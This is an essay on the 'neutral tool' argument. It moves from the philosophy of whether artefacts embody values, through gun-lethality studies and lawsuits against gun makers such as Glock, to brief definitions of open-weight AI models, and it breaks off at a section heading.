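# The neutral tool argument, from firearms and encryption to open-weight AI models

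## What the neutral tool argument claims

The neutral tool argument holds that a tool has no values of its own, so its makers are not to blame when somebody misuses it, and the law should regulate only how the tool is used. Its best-known form is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". The National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' organisation, was issuing a version of it on bumper stickers by the late 1970s. Other people have since made the same argument about encryption software, the files that let a 3D printer make a gun and, in a 2026 dispute, AI models that anyone can download.

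The idea has many supporters outside the gun lobby. In *Technology and Neutrality*, the philosopher Sybren Heyndels (2023) quotes Noam Chomsky comparing technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry observing that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. According to Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), academic philosophers of technology mostly reject the view, but it remains common among developers and the general public.

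### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who makes the neutral tool argument may be making any of four claims, and often makes several at once. The value claim is that artefacts do not contain or express values. The substitution claim is that a determined person without this tool would do the same harm with another. The responsibility claim is that blame and liability fall on the user, not the maker. The regulation claim is that the law should restrict harmful uses of the tool, not its making or sharing.

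Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a fertiliser was made to improve harvests and nothing in its design favours bombing, the value claim is true of it, even if a bomber can turn it into an explosive. The substitution claim may still be false, because if the other ingredients a bomber could get are harder to find and fail more often, fewer bombs go off where shops don't stock the fertiliser. If the makers had no way of knowing who bought it, the responsibility claim holds for them, but a legislature can still sensibly require buyers to show identification, since a rule about sales doesn't imply that the makers did anything wrong. A shopkeeper who sells a sack to a man who has just described his plan for a bomb is to blame even if the substitution claim is true of that sale because another shop nearby would have sold him the same sack. The regulation claim can also be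 true when the value claim is false. A board game built around racist caricatures clearly expresses a value, but a country with strong protections for speech may still leave it on sale.

People who find the slogan persuasive tend to move from the value claim to the responsibility claim and then to the regulation claim, though neither step follows automatically. John Danaher, in a 2017 essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, notes that neutrality seems to absolve inventors of the ill effects of their inventions and seems to favour a general policy of open innovation. Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech, the philosopher who has defended the value claim at greatest length, doesn't fully accept even the first step, because he thinks a machine's makers may be to blame even though the machine is not. In his chapter in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a 2014 collection edited by Kroes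 and Verbeek, he gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail when a child runs into the road. Pitt blames the driver if the driver skipped the inspections. If the brakes themselves were faulty, he blames whoever installed or inspected them, and he adds that the people who design and make a machine are responsible for its proper function.

The substitution claim is a claim about behaviour, and no analysis of what a value is will settle it. The philosopher David Morrow, whose argument Danaher retells for the IEET, starts from the observation that technology changes what things cost. A woman who lives three hours from New York goes to her local theatre, because a Broadway show would take nine hours of her day. A fast train cuts the outing to five hours and she starts going to Broadway. Her tastes are the same as before. Morrow's less cheerful example is fishing, where industrial gear makes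 it cheap for each boat to take too much, and ordinary people with ordinary motives empty the sea. (Danaher adds that the effect runs both ways, since cheap monitoring also makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota.)

If Morrow is right, the substitution claim depends heavily on the word "determined". The claim is plausible for people who would do harm whatever it takes, but much less plausible for those who would do it only if it were quick and easy. Finding out how many people there are of each kind requires counting, as researchers did with shootings in Boston.

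### Can an object embody a value?

Philosophers have spent most of their effort on the value claim. Pitt states it flatly: "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values." Miller, who disagrees with him, reconstructs the argument from two premises:

1. If artefacts embody values in any non-trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically, from the artefacts.
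2. It is not possible to identify values from artefacts in this way.

It follows that artefacts embody no values, or embody them only trivially.

To support the second premise, Pitt imagines the drawing of a road bridge that critics have called racist. The bridge's height, which someone might point to as the value, is given as a distance, just as the depth of the roadbed is, and nothing on the sheet marks one as a value and the other as mere engineering. The finished bridge doesn't show a value either, since it is made of brick and stone. Pitt also asks whose value it would be. The football stadium at his university means prestige to its president, a route to a professional career to the players and pride in the place to others, and nothing in the concrete singles out one of these.

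Pitt also has a fallback argument, which he says is the version he defends more seriously. Even if artefacts could contain values, he argues, they would contain too many for any one to be singled out. An F-16 fighter results from a very long chain of decisions by designers, managers, manufacturers and salespeople, and every decision involves values. Picking out one of those values would be arbitrary, and calling the aircraft "value-laden" would tell us only that people made it.

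The weak point is Pitt's definition of a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates action. Bridges don't endorse anything, so this definition makes the second premise true by stipulation, and Pitt himself says that winning that way would be cheating. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels makes a simpler correction, which is to distinguish a value such as fairness from people's endorsement of it. Under either definition, whether the second premise is true becomes an open question again.

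The bridge in Pitt's example comes from Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), probably the most famous essay in this debate. Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks from the 1920s to the 1970s, put some two hundred low overpasses across the parkways of Long Island. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses stood twelve feet tall. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner argued that Moses meant to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, off the parkways and so limit their access to his park at Jones Beach. If that is right, the bridges had a purpose beyond carrying cars, and anyone who looks only at how people use a bridge will miss it.

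But the history may be wrong. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in Caro's book. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with a planner who had measured a bridge with his arm and who spoke to Caro almost half a century after the events. American civil engineers told Joerges that the bridges were low because the parkways excluded commercial traffic anyway and higher bridges would have cost much more. Joerges still considered Moses a "structural racist", but thought he built his parkways much as other parks commissioners built theirs.

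This dispute damages Winner's example, and I think it is fair to say that it damages Pitt's second premise too.

The two sides disagree about a matter of fact, what Moses intended, and they cite interviews, traffic rules and building costs as evidence. Historians investigate such intentions all the time, as Heyndels points out. The work is difficult and they sometimes get it wrong, but nobody concludes that it is impossible.

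Winner also gave examples in which nobody intended harm. The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, cost more than $50,000 and was economical only on very large farms. California had about four thousand tomato growers in the early 1960s and about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two people who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted this to happen, but Winner still called the harvester an embodiment of a social order. A follower of Pitt can accept these figures and reply that they describe the machine's effects in an economy that already favoured big growers, and that such effects do not amount to values in the machine itself.

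That reply doesn't work against the sea dike, an example that Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes use in the same collection as Pitt. A knife's function is to cut, which can be described without mentioning any good that comes of it, such as a meal. But a dike's function is to protect the people behind it from the sea, so describing it already involves their safety, which is a value. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that an artefact embodies a value when its designed properties can contribute to that value, and can do so because someone designed it for that purpose. A pacemaker designed so badly that it is likely to kill its wearer does not embody care for life, even if its designers meant well. An embodied value is also not always realised in use. A speed bump is designed for road safety, but on a racing circuit it becomes a test of skill.

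Their account relies heavily on designers, but people also use artefacts in ways no designer intended. Heyndels therefore also takes into account the uses that keep an artefact in existence. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but killing became one of the reasons people kept making it. On this view, a tool's values can change after it is made.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, co-editor of the collection, disputes the gun slogan. In a passage Miller quotes, Verbeek argues that a gun changes a situation by making the person holding it a potential gunman and the adversary a potential victim, so the agency in a shooting lies in the combination of person and gun. Miller is friendly to Verbeek's wider project but doubts this argument because it rests on what carrying a gun is like. That varies from person to person, and it is unclear whose experience should count. Miller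 carried an M-16 rifle through about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger.

Verbeek's reply can perhaps be tested. If carrying a gun makes some people readier to shoot, there should be more shootings, and a criminologist can look for that increase. Finding one would be evidence against the substitution claim but would barely affect the value claim. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg makes a historical argument with much the same limitation in *On Guns and other Devices*. Guns let an untrained commoner kill a samurai who had practised the sword since childhood, and Feenberg suggests that Japan's rulers brought gun makers under state control for this reason. The weapon plainly affected who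 held power, but that doesn't settle whether it embodied equality.

### Miller's test, a knife and a bench

Under Miller's test, which does not depend on anyone's feelings, an artefact embodies a value if it has features needed for a value-laden function and those features have no other reasonable justification.

Try it on a kitchen knife. Stabbing someone is certainly a value-laden function, and a sharp blade is needed for it. But a cook needs the sharp blade as well, so the edge has an excellent other justification and the knife does not meet the test. (The point of the knife is a slightly harder case than the edge. A cook wants it for boning a chicken and has no use for it when slicing bread.)

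Some city benches have high bars that divide them into single seats and stop a homeless person from lying down. The most obvious other justification for the bars is that an armrest helps an elderly person stand up. That would explain a low armrest at each end, and perhaps one in the middle, but not bars that are higher and closer together than anyone needs for standing up. If nothing else explains the bars, the bench embodies hostility to people who sleep outdoors. The test therefore depends on what counts as a "reasonable justification", and applying it means comparing the actual design with others that would have served the legitimate users equally well.

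Miller presents the test as sufficient but not necessary, so an artefact can fail it without being neutral. He mentions an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The camera fails the test because nobody needed the defect for anything, but Miller still thinks the defect revealed what the camera's makers had assumed about their customers.

Miller also answers Pitt's fallback, arguing that the claim that artefacts carry values is not trivial, because artefacts last. People can change a decision that exists only in their minds, but the builders of the New York subway filled it with staircases and narrow platforms, and making it fully accessible to disabled passengers now would mean digging much of it up again. This argument seems right, and it applies with some force to anything that people can copy but cannot recall.

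### What one counterexample proves

Heyndels thinks that Miller reaches the right conclusion with a weak argument. Miller had argued, for instance, that a danger sign embodies safety partly through its shape and the way it reflects headlights. A defender of neutrality can grant that the message needs suitable material and still insist that the material does not determine the message. Heyndels instead objects to the assumption behind Pitt's second premise, that an artefact is only a physical object. You cannot tell that a hammer is a bad one from its weight and measurements alone, because "bad" refers to what a hammer is for. Biologists identify the functions of organs by empirical research, and historians and anthropologists do the same for artefacts. Once we know what a thing is for, we can often identify the values involved.

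Pitt's thesis in its strong form is that artefacts *cannot* embody values. This covers every possible artefact, so a single possible counterexample refutes it, and even a fictional version of the Robert Moses story would be enough. There are also real counterexamples, such as the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which Miller discusses. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and no means of keeping one person's ashes apart from another's. It would be strange to call them neutral objects that happened to fall into bad hands.

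But the refutation is also easy, because a single example, such as the furnaces or the dike, is enough to show that some artefacts embody values. As Heyndels says, a critic who gives such an example can still agree that other artefacts are neutral. The example does not show whether guns, ciphers or the files that make up an AI model are neutral, so each has to be examined separately. Even if they were neutral, that would not settle what to do about them, since the fertiliser in the earlier example was neutral and a legislature still had good reason to control its sale.

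### Some terms, and four questions

Most of the disputed technologies are dual use, a term for knowledge or tools that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The term is only descriptive, and it applies to kitchen knives as well as to research on dangerous viruses.

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. They are stored in files that people can copy like any others. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can see requests and refuse some of them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of data, to change its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can try this, including someone who wants to remove the developer's safeguards against misuse.

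Four questions do more to decide a particular case than the general thesis about values does.

1. Does the tool change the outcome, compared with the substitutes that people could actually get? This is the substitution claim turned into something measurable. In arguments about AI the usual name for the difference is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

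2. Could the maker have designed it otherwise, at a cost that legitimate users would tolerate? Leave the high bars off the bench and people who want to sit lose very little. Blunt the kitchen knife and it is useless to the cook. Many cases lie between these two, and there the size of the cost matters more than whether there is one.

3. Can the maker observe how people use the tool, refuse a customer, or recall it after release? The responsibility claim is most convincing where control ends at the sale. The developer of a closed model keeps a good deal of control, while a developer who publishes weights gives most of it up, and has to do any refusing beforehand.

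4. Does the tool help defenders as much as attackers? A cipher protects a bank's records and a smuggler's messages equally well. Where the balance is even, or favours defenders, a restriction may take away more protection than it prevents harm, and the regulation claim is at its strongest. Where attackers gain much more, its supporters need some other reason for leaving the tool alone.

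## Does the weapon change the outcome? Shootings in Boston

Researchers can test the substitution claim by comparing the outcomes of attacks with different weapons. They have done this with guns since the 1960s.

The earliest printed use recorded in Barry Popik's history of the phrase, *Guns don’t kill people—people kill people*, is from 31 May 1959. Fred Roff, the president of the gun maker Colt, was quoted in an Associated Press article about television westerns and soaring gun sales. He said that guns should reach only people who knew how to use them safely, and added, "Guns don't kill people. People kill people." Roff meant it as a safety message, but within a few years people were using it to argue against gun laws. In 1963 a Nebraska reader complained to an Omaha newspaper that the same reasoning would rule out controls on dope and poison. According to Popik, the phrase was popular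 with members of the National Rifle Association (NRA) but was never its official slogan. In June 2026, NRA Women's *4 Gun Sayings That Are Absolutely True … and 3 That Aren’t* still listed it among the true sayings and described guns as "simply tools".

Some people who repeat the slogan also predict that killers without guns would use other weapons. The libertarian magazine Reason (1977) wrote that without firearms "the enraged householder will prove just as deadly" with the other lethal instruments around the house. The best-known academic support came from the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang, who studied homicide in Philadelphia in the 1950s. He thought that taking away the gun would prevent few killings, because "the offender would select some other weapon to achieve the same destructive goal". He made an exception for killings of or by police officers. But this was his opinion, and he said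 that measuring the effect would require knowing how many shootings would otherwise have been stabbings or beatings.

### Fights in Chicago

In a 1968 article, *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, Franklin Zimring, then a young law professor, tried to estimate that number from Chicago police records. He agreed with Wolfgang about one kind of killer, the gangland assassin, who would turn to something like dynamite if he couldn't get a gun.

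But in Chicago in 1967, 82% of killings grew out of altercations over money, drink, domestic matters and so on. In 54%, the police noted that the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30% of those shot dead had more than one wound, so most of their killers had probably stopped with bullets left. Zimring inferred that many killers had not firmly decided to kill. In his view, they meant to hurt someone, had some awareness that the person might die, and stopped once they had won the fight. In such an ambiguous attack, whether the victim lives may depend on the weapon at hand.

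To measure the difference, Zimring compared the gun with the most dangerous weapon that attackers would probably use instead, which in Chicago was a knife, rather than the most dangerous one they could use. The choice of substitute also matters beyond guns, including in arguments about the marginal risk of AI models, because almost any tool looks redundant when compared with everything an attacker could conceivably find.

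Between 1965 and 1967 the Chicago police recorded 16,518 knife attacks, of which 391 were fatal, and 6,360 gun attacks, of which 777 were fatal. The death rate was 2.4% for knives and 12.2% for guns, about five times as high.

The obvious objection is that people who attack with knives may be less serious about it. Zimring checked this by going through four weeks of assault reports from late 1967 to see where the wounds were. Of the knife attacks, 70% had hit the head, neck, trunk or shoulders, against 56% of the gun attacks, so the knife attackers didn't seem to be holding back. He then made the comparison as unfavourable to his own view as he could, counting every gun attack as serious but only those knife attacks that left a puncture wound in a vital area. Guns were still two and a half times as deadly. Zimring nevertheless refused to predict how many lives Chicago would save without guns,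 since he couldn't tell how many of the killers had been single-minded. The words "quite substantial", he wrote, were as far as the data would take him. (Reason later reported that a Cambridge University study had rejected his method.)

Wound locations can't completely rule out that people who bring a gun to a fight differ from people who pick up a knife. Comparing guns with other guns removes much of this problem. *The Medium Is the Message* (Zimring, 1972) did this and found that fatal and non-fatal shootings were alike in their circumstances and in the people involved, but that the chance of death rose sharply with the calibre of the gun, roughly the width of its bullet. Zimring called this effect of the weapon "instrumentality".

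### Calibre in Boston

Anthony Braga, a criminologist at Northeastern University, and Philip Cook, a public policy professor at Duke University, repeated the 1972 analysis with better records and published the results in 2018. They summarize the work in *Guns Do Kill People*, published in The Regulatory Review.

An ideal experiment would assign guns of different calibres to attackers at random. Determined and skilled attackers would then be spread evenly across the calibres, so any difference in deaths would have to come from the guns. Nobody can run that experiment, but if criminals use whatever gun they can get, calibre may be nearly as good as random. One way to check is to compare the wounds. If more determined shooters chose bigger guns, shootings with bigger guns should show more wounds, or wounds in more dangerous places.

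Braga and Cook started with all 221 gun homicides in Boston from 2010 to 2014. They added a random sample of 300 of the 1,012 people who survived criminal shootings in those years, taking 60 from each year. After dropping shotgun cases and a few misclassified ones, they had 220 deaths and 291 survivors. The two groups were very similar. Most were young Black or Hispanic men, with an average of about 12 previous court arraignments, and about two thirds of the shootings in each group were gang-related. The one clear difference was that 25% of the fatal shootings happened indoors, compared with 13% of the nonfatal ones.

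The police had identified the calibre in 367 cases, 183 of them fatal. Braga and Cook sorted the guns into small (.22, .25 and .32), medium (.38, .380 and 9 mm) and large (.357 magnum and above). Calibre was associated with whether the victim died, but they found no statistically significant link between calibre and the number or location of the wounds, the victim's characteristics or the circumstances of the shooting.

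| Calibre | Died | Survived (sampled) | Share who died, in the sample | Rough share who died, all Boston victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23 | 38 | 38% | 12% |
| Medium | 100 | 113 | 47% | 16% |
| Large | 60 | 33 | 65% | 28% |

The shares in the sample are far higher than the real death rates because the researchers included nearly every death but fewer than a third of the survivors. The police also knew the calibre more often when the victim had died. The last column corrects for both by counting each survivor in the table as 5.5 people and each death as 1.2. The correction is rough because it assumes that the cases with unknown calibre resembled the rest.

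Braga and Cook report odds ratios, which this kind of sampling doesn't distort. The odds of death are the number of people who died divided by the number who survived. After adjusting for the victim's sex, race, age and criminal history, the neighbourhood, and whether the shooting was indoors, they found that the odds of death were 2.25 times as high with a medium-calibre gun as with a small one, and 4.54 times as high with a large one. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 1.37 to 3.70 and 2.37 to 8.70. Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Braga and Cook themselves describe the "likelihood" of death as nearly five times greater with large guns, but on the corrected shares it was somewhat more than twice as great.

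They used their model to simulate what would have happened if every shooter had fired a small-calibre gun and nothing else had changed. Simulated gun homicides fell by 39.5%. That figure is approximate because the simulation used the inflated probabilities of death, and the inflation only partly cancels out. A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. If all the victims had died at the small-calibre rate of about 12%, instead of the actual 18%, Boston would have had about a third fewer gun deaths.

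The unadjusted odds ratios count slightly against the study. They are only about 1.5 and 3.0, and if calibre were as good as random, adjusting for the victim and the neighbourhood should have changed them very little. In the raw counts, the gap between small and medium guns could easily be due to chance, but the gap between small and large guns is much harder to explain that way.

### The NRA's two replies

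The NRA's lobbying arm, the Institute for Legislative Action (NRA-ILA), replied twice. Its *Government-funded Researchers Discover Basic Ballistics* (2018) dismissed the finding as obvious. It pointed out that a heavier, faster bullet carries more energy, that gun owners constantly argue about calibres, and that the FBI changed its ammunition after a 1986 shootout in Miami because it thought its 9 mm rounds had prolonged the fight. The article took the slogan to mean that guns are inanimate objects without moral properties, and said it was never about how deadly different weapons are.

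This is consistent as a defence of the value claim, but it contradicts the substitution claim, at least between one gun and another. If everybody knows that bigger bullets kill more people, the shooter's intent can't be the only thing that decides who dies. The NRA Women article makes a similar concession when it praises the gun for letting a smaller person resist a bigger one "in a way that no other tool does nearly as effectively". If no substitute comes close for self-defence, it is hard to see why a knife should do just as well for murder.

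NRA-ILA also stressed how few people do most of the shooting. It cited an article reporting that, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, 1% of Boston's 15-to-24-year-olds committed more than half of the city's murders. This is a good reason for the police to concentrate on those people. It is also compatible with what Braga and Cook found, because a small group of violent young men will kill more people with .45s than with .22s.

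The second, more technical reply, NRA-ILA's *New York Times Resurrects Flawed Study* (2019), pointed out that the main regression left out the number and location of the wounds, which affect whether somebody dies. Leaving them out would bias the result only if they also varied with calibre. Braga and Cook had found no significant link, but with so few cases they could have missed one. Their estimates imply that the ratio of large-calibre to small-calibre guns was about twice as high in shootings that hit the head or neck as in shootings that hit only a limb, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 6.7 times. The estimate for wounds to the chest, back and abdomen was in the opposite direction. Braga and Cook write that the effect of calibre stayed strong in two alternative models, but their published table shows only the main one. The NRA's objection is therefore fair, although it gives no reason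 to think that the effect would disappear if the wounds were included.

Braga and Cook acknowledge the other main weakness, that they had no direct measure of intent. People with large guns may have been more determined or more skilful in ways that wounds don't reveal. The study also covers only one city over five years, and its simulation assumes that people with smaller guns would behave the same way. They might fire more often, since small-calibre guns generally recoil less and hold more rounds. But in Boston, the number of shots was unrelated to calibre.

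### When there is no gun

The Boston study compares some guns with others. The effect of a law that kept some people from having a gun at all is a separate question, on which experts disagree sharply.

Morral, Schell and Tankard (2018), in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, surveyed researchers, advocates and congressional staff for RAND, an American research organisation. They asked what percentage of the gun homicides prevented by a successful policy would instead be committed by other means. The median answer was 90% among experts who favoured permissive gun laws and 20% among those who favoured restrictive ones. The middle halves of the two groups' answers did not overlap.

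But the wording seems to have mattered. For the second edition of the report, Smart, Morral and Schell (2021) asked more broadly how the number of other homicides would change if 100 gun homicides were prevented. Respondents could now say that it would fall, for example because preventing a killing can also prevent a revenge attack. The permissive experts' median answer was a rise of 25, and the restrictive experts' a rise of 2. The sample had changed too, so Smart and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from the drop. Even so, the typical permissive expert in 2020 expected such a policy to prevent three quarters of those deaths outright, which is far from expecting the substitutes to be "just as deadly".

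These are opinions, and only 26 of the 173 experts across both surveys were in the permissive group. They do show what the argument is about. Both groups wanted above all to reduce gun suicides and gun homicides, and their disagreement over particular laws closely followed their disagreement over what those laws would do. (Smart and colleagues add that some experts may have bent their estimates to fit the laws they already liked.)

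Anyone testing for substitution has to count all homicides, since stabbings could rise as gun homicides fall. A survey published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers total murder rates for this reason. In the final edition of its review of gun laws, which draws on 207 studies, RAND (2026) reports increased confidence that permit-to-purchase laws, which require a buyer to get a permit first, may reduce total homicides as well as gun homicides. Such a reduction would mean that other weapons had not fully replaced guns.

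Suicide is a second test, and it accounts for more gun deaths in the United States than homicide does. Wolfgang's assumption may seem most natural here, since people can easily imagine that someone who wants to die will find a way. Both groups of experts expected more substitution here. In 2020, the permissive experts' median estimate was that every 100 gun suicides prevented would lead to 50 additional suicides by other means. The restrictive experts' median estimate was 4.

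In the RAND review's companion data tool, household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between American states, more than any other factor examined. Such a strong pattern would have no obvious explanation if everyone without a gun found another method. But the figure alone can't show how many deaths guns cause, because states with many guns differ from other states in many ways, and Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide rates than states with similar gun ownership.

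Laws that require adults to store guns out of children's reach come closer to isolating the effect of access, because they don't directly change how a young person feels. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, RAND gives its highest evidence rating to the finding that these laws reduce gun suicides, gun homicides and accidental shootings among young people. The evidence again covers only gun deaths, so it doesn't show how many young people turned to another method. It does show that making a gun harder to reach can keep that gun from being used.

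### Which laws, and whose fault

This evidence contradicts the claim that only intent matters. Zimring's comparison of guns with knives and the Boston comparison of guns with other guns have different weaknesses, but both indicate that the weapon affects the outcome. Some killers would certainly find another weapon, and some of their victims would still die, but far too few for the slogan to be accurate as a prediction.

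It doesn't follow that any particular gun law works, and Braga and Cook note that their result can't show that a given regulation would be worth its costs. NRA-ILA suggests that earlier restrictions on "Saturday night specials", small and usually low-calibre handguns, probably led criminals to use larger calibres, though it offers no figures. If it is right, those laws made shootings deadlier because the type of weapon affects the outcome.

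The evidence also doesn't reduce the shooter's blame. If anything, it suggests that some shooters deserve more blame than the law gives them. Courts reserve their heaviest sentences for cases in which the victim dies, as though death showed how determined the attacker was. But if Zimring, Braga and Cook are right, a man whose victim survives a .22 wound may have had the same intent as a man whose victim dies of a .45 wound. Whether the gun's manufacturer shares the blame is a separate question.

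## Glock pistols and the liability of gun makers

American law gives gun makers unusual protection against lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Around 2000, dozens of cities and counties sued the industry to recover the costs of gun violence. Congress stopped most such suits in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which nearly writes the responsibility claim into law. The Act bars any "qualified civil liability action", which is roughly a suit against a licensed maker or seller of guns for harm that somebody else caused by misusing one.

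Most other manufacturers have no such protection. Under New Jersey's general product law, for instance, a company can be liable even when a customer misused its product, if the misuse was "objectively foreseeable". People who cite the 2005 Act to support the responsibility claim are therefore relying on an exception that Congress made for one industry.

The Act has six exceptions. Victims can still sue anyone convicted of supplying a gun for use in a crime, a seller who negligently supplied one to somebody dangerous, or a company that broke a contract or warranty. The US Attorney General can still enforce federal gun laws. The other two exceptions matter more for gun design. The defect exception covers injuries from a faulty design, but if the person who fired the gun chose to commit a crime, the Act treats that crime as the sole legal cause of the injury. The predicate exception applies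 when a company "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute applicable to the sale or marketing" of its product. The violation must also be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

### Mexico's suit

Mexico tried to use the predicate exception when it sued seven American manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson and Glock, and one distributor. According to Celis (2025), a legal scholar at Maastricht University, Mexico's basic theory was that the companies had failed to take reasonable care to prevent gun trafficking. Because carelessness alone does not violate a gun-sale statute, Mexico alleged that the companies had aided and abetted American dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers.

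According to Mexico, the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were breaking the law, and put no limits on practices such as bulk sales. Mexico also objected to the companies' designs, which included military-style rifles that the cartels liked, pistols with Spanish names and engravings from Mexican history, and guns with serial numbers that criminals could easily remove.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico on 5 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that to aid a crime, a person has to take part in it as something he wants to succeed. A shopkeeper who sells to everybody on the same terms does not meet that test merely by knowing that a few customers will misuse the goods. The law firm Weil (2025) summarises the rule as requiring a merchant to knowingly take steps to promote the crime.

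Kagan contrasted this with a 1943 case about a mail-order drug company, which had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than a legitimate practice could use and encouraged the large orders. Mexico, by contrast, accused the manufacturers of helping unnamed dealers and did not identify particular illegal sales that any manufacturer had assisted. Kagan added that a failure to act rarely counts as aiding unless the person had a separate duty to act.

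She dealt with the design allegations quickly. She wrote that many law-abiding Americans buy military-style rifles, and that many law-abiding Hispanic Americans may like the engravings. Federal law did not require the companies to make serial numbers harder to remove, and failing to do so did not make them accomplices. This passage is the part of the opinion closest to the dispute about Glock.

The Court's ruling still allows some suits against gun makers. Kagan wrote that the predicate exception "opens a path to making a gun manufacturer civilly liable" for a third party's misuse of its weapons. Because Mexico had failed to show aiding, the Court did not decide whether the companies' conduct was a close enough cause of the violence. ACRU's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Mexico’s Attempt to Blame American Gun Manufacturers* (2025) quotes a separate opinion in which Justice Clarence Thomas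 said the Act might require a court to find the company guilty of, or liable for, the underlying violation before anyone could sue over the harm. If the Court adopts that reading, the predicate exception will become much narrower.

### New Jersey's case against Glock

A small illegal part, usually called a switch, can turn some semi-automatic pistols into automatic weapons, which keep firing while the shooter holds down the trigger instead of firing one round per pull. In April 2023, according to New Jersey's attorney general, a shooter at a public housing complex in Newark fired 28 rounds in just over a second and injured three people.

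New Jersey sued Glock in 2024. The state alleges that Glock knew for years that its pistols were unusually easy to convert to automatic fire, and kept the design although police and government officials repeatedly asked for a change. It also alleges that Glock had shown in Europe that it could change the design. Glock makes a pistol with an automatic setting, which the state cites as further evidence that the company understood what its basic design could do.

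On 14 October 2025, Judge Lisa Adubato of the Superior Court of New Jersey let the case go ahead in her *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge deciding such a motion has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and consider only whether they would support a legal claim, so Adubato did not find that Glock had done what New Jersey alleges or that it was liable.

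Glock's main argument was that Congress had barred exactly this kind of suit. Criminals had altered lawful pistols after the sale, and the harm came from those criminals. The state answered that it was suing over Glock's own conduct, namely its design, marketing and distribution. Adubato agreed that the predicate exception could apply even though other people had pulled the triggers. (The state also argued that Glock's Austrian parent company has no federal licence and so gets no protection from the Act. Adubato did not rule on that point.)

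Glock then argued that the exception did not apply. New Jersey had sued under its public nuisance law for the gun industry, which penalises "unreasonable" conduct and treats it as a proximate cause of harm even when a criminal's act comes in between. Glock said so loose a standard could not meet the federal requirement of a knowing violation. The state responded by pleading three further violations: causing the manufacture of illegal machine guns, aiding and abetting their manufacture and possession, and breaking the state's product liability law. Adubato held that the complaint plausibly alleged knowing violations.

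The Mexico ruling, which the Supreme Court issued while Glock's motion was pending, was the hardest point for New Jersey. Adubato accepted that general awareness of misuse is not enough. But New Jersey says that Glock "deliberately designed" pistols that people could readily convert, and she thought this went further than anything Mexico had alleged. If proved, she wrote, these facts would "approach the conscious and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" that the Supreme Court requires. "Approach" is cautious, because a company that only comes close to aiding a crime has not aided it. She also wrote that the Court had criticized Mexico for failing to tie the companies' conduct to specific statutes, but the page she cited is from Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion. Under the Court's own opinion, New Jersey has more to explain, particularly about the serial numbers.

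On product liability, Glock argued that its pistols are safe when used as semi-automatics, and that a later crime breaks the causal link between the sale and the injury. Adubato replied that New Jersey law holds makers liable for misuse they could foresee. The state had alleged that Glock foresaw conversion and refused to adopt workable alternatives, and those allegations were enough for now. She also rejected an argument that state law bars the attorney general from using product liability in a nuisance case.

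Under the 2005 Act's defect exception, the shooter's crime is the sole legal cause. This part of the ruling lets New Jersey avoid that rule by treating a violation of its product liability law as grounds for the predicate exception. If every state can do this, the limit Congress placed on defect claims will have little effect. Adubato did not discuss this problem, but an appeals court may well have to.

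Glock's remaining objections were constitutional, and she rejected all four.

| Glock's objection | New Jersey's answer | Adubato's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The nuisance law burdens trade between states | It concerns sales in New Jersey and treats local and outside companies alike | The law addresses local dangers and does not discriminate |
| It restricts truthful advertising | It targets conduct, and any effect on speech is incidental | The case is about design, manufacture and distribution, with advertising only as evidence |
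| "Reasonable" is too vague a standard | Courts use similar standards throughout injury law | The standard is commonplace, and the complaint tells Glock what it allegedly did |
| It restricts the sale of pistols that people commonly own for self-defence | The Second Amendment gives nobody a right to sell guns | States may put conditions on commercial sales |

The nuisance law remains in dispute. The Shooting Wire (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that the industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), could challenge it.

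Chicago, Maryland and Philadelphia have also sued Glock. Delaware's attorney general sued in October 2026 (Reynolds, 2026, *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*), and Minnesota's suit was still pending on 16 November 2026 (O'Neal, 2026, *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*). A plaintiff who defeats a motion to dismiss must still prove the case, and the ruling can be reversed on appeal. Mexico, for example, persuaded a federal appeals court to let its suit proceed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

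### Banning the design instead

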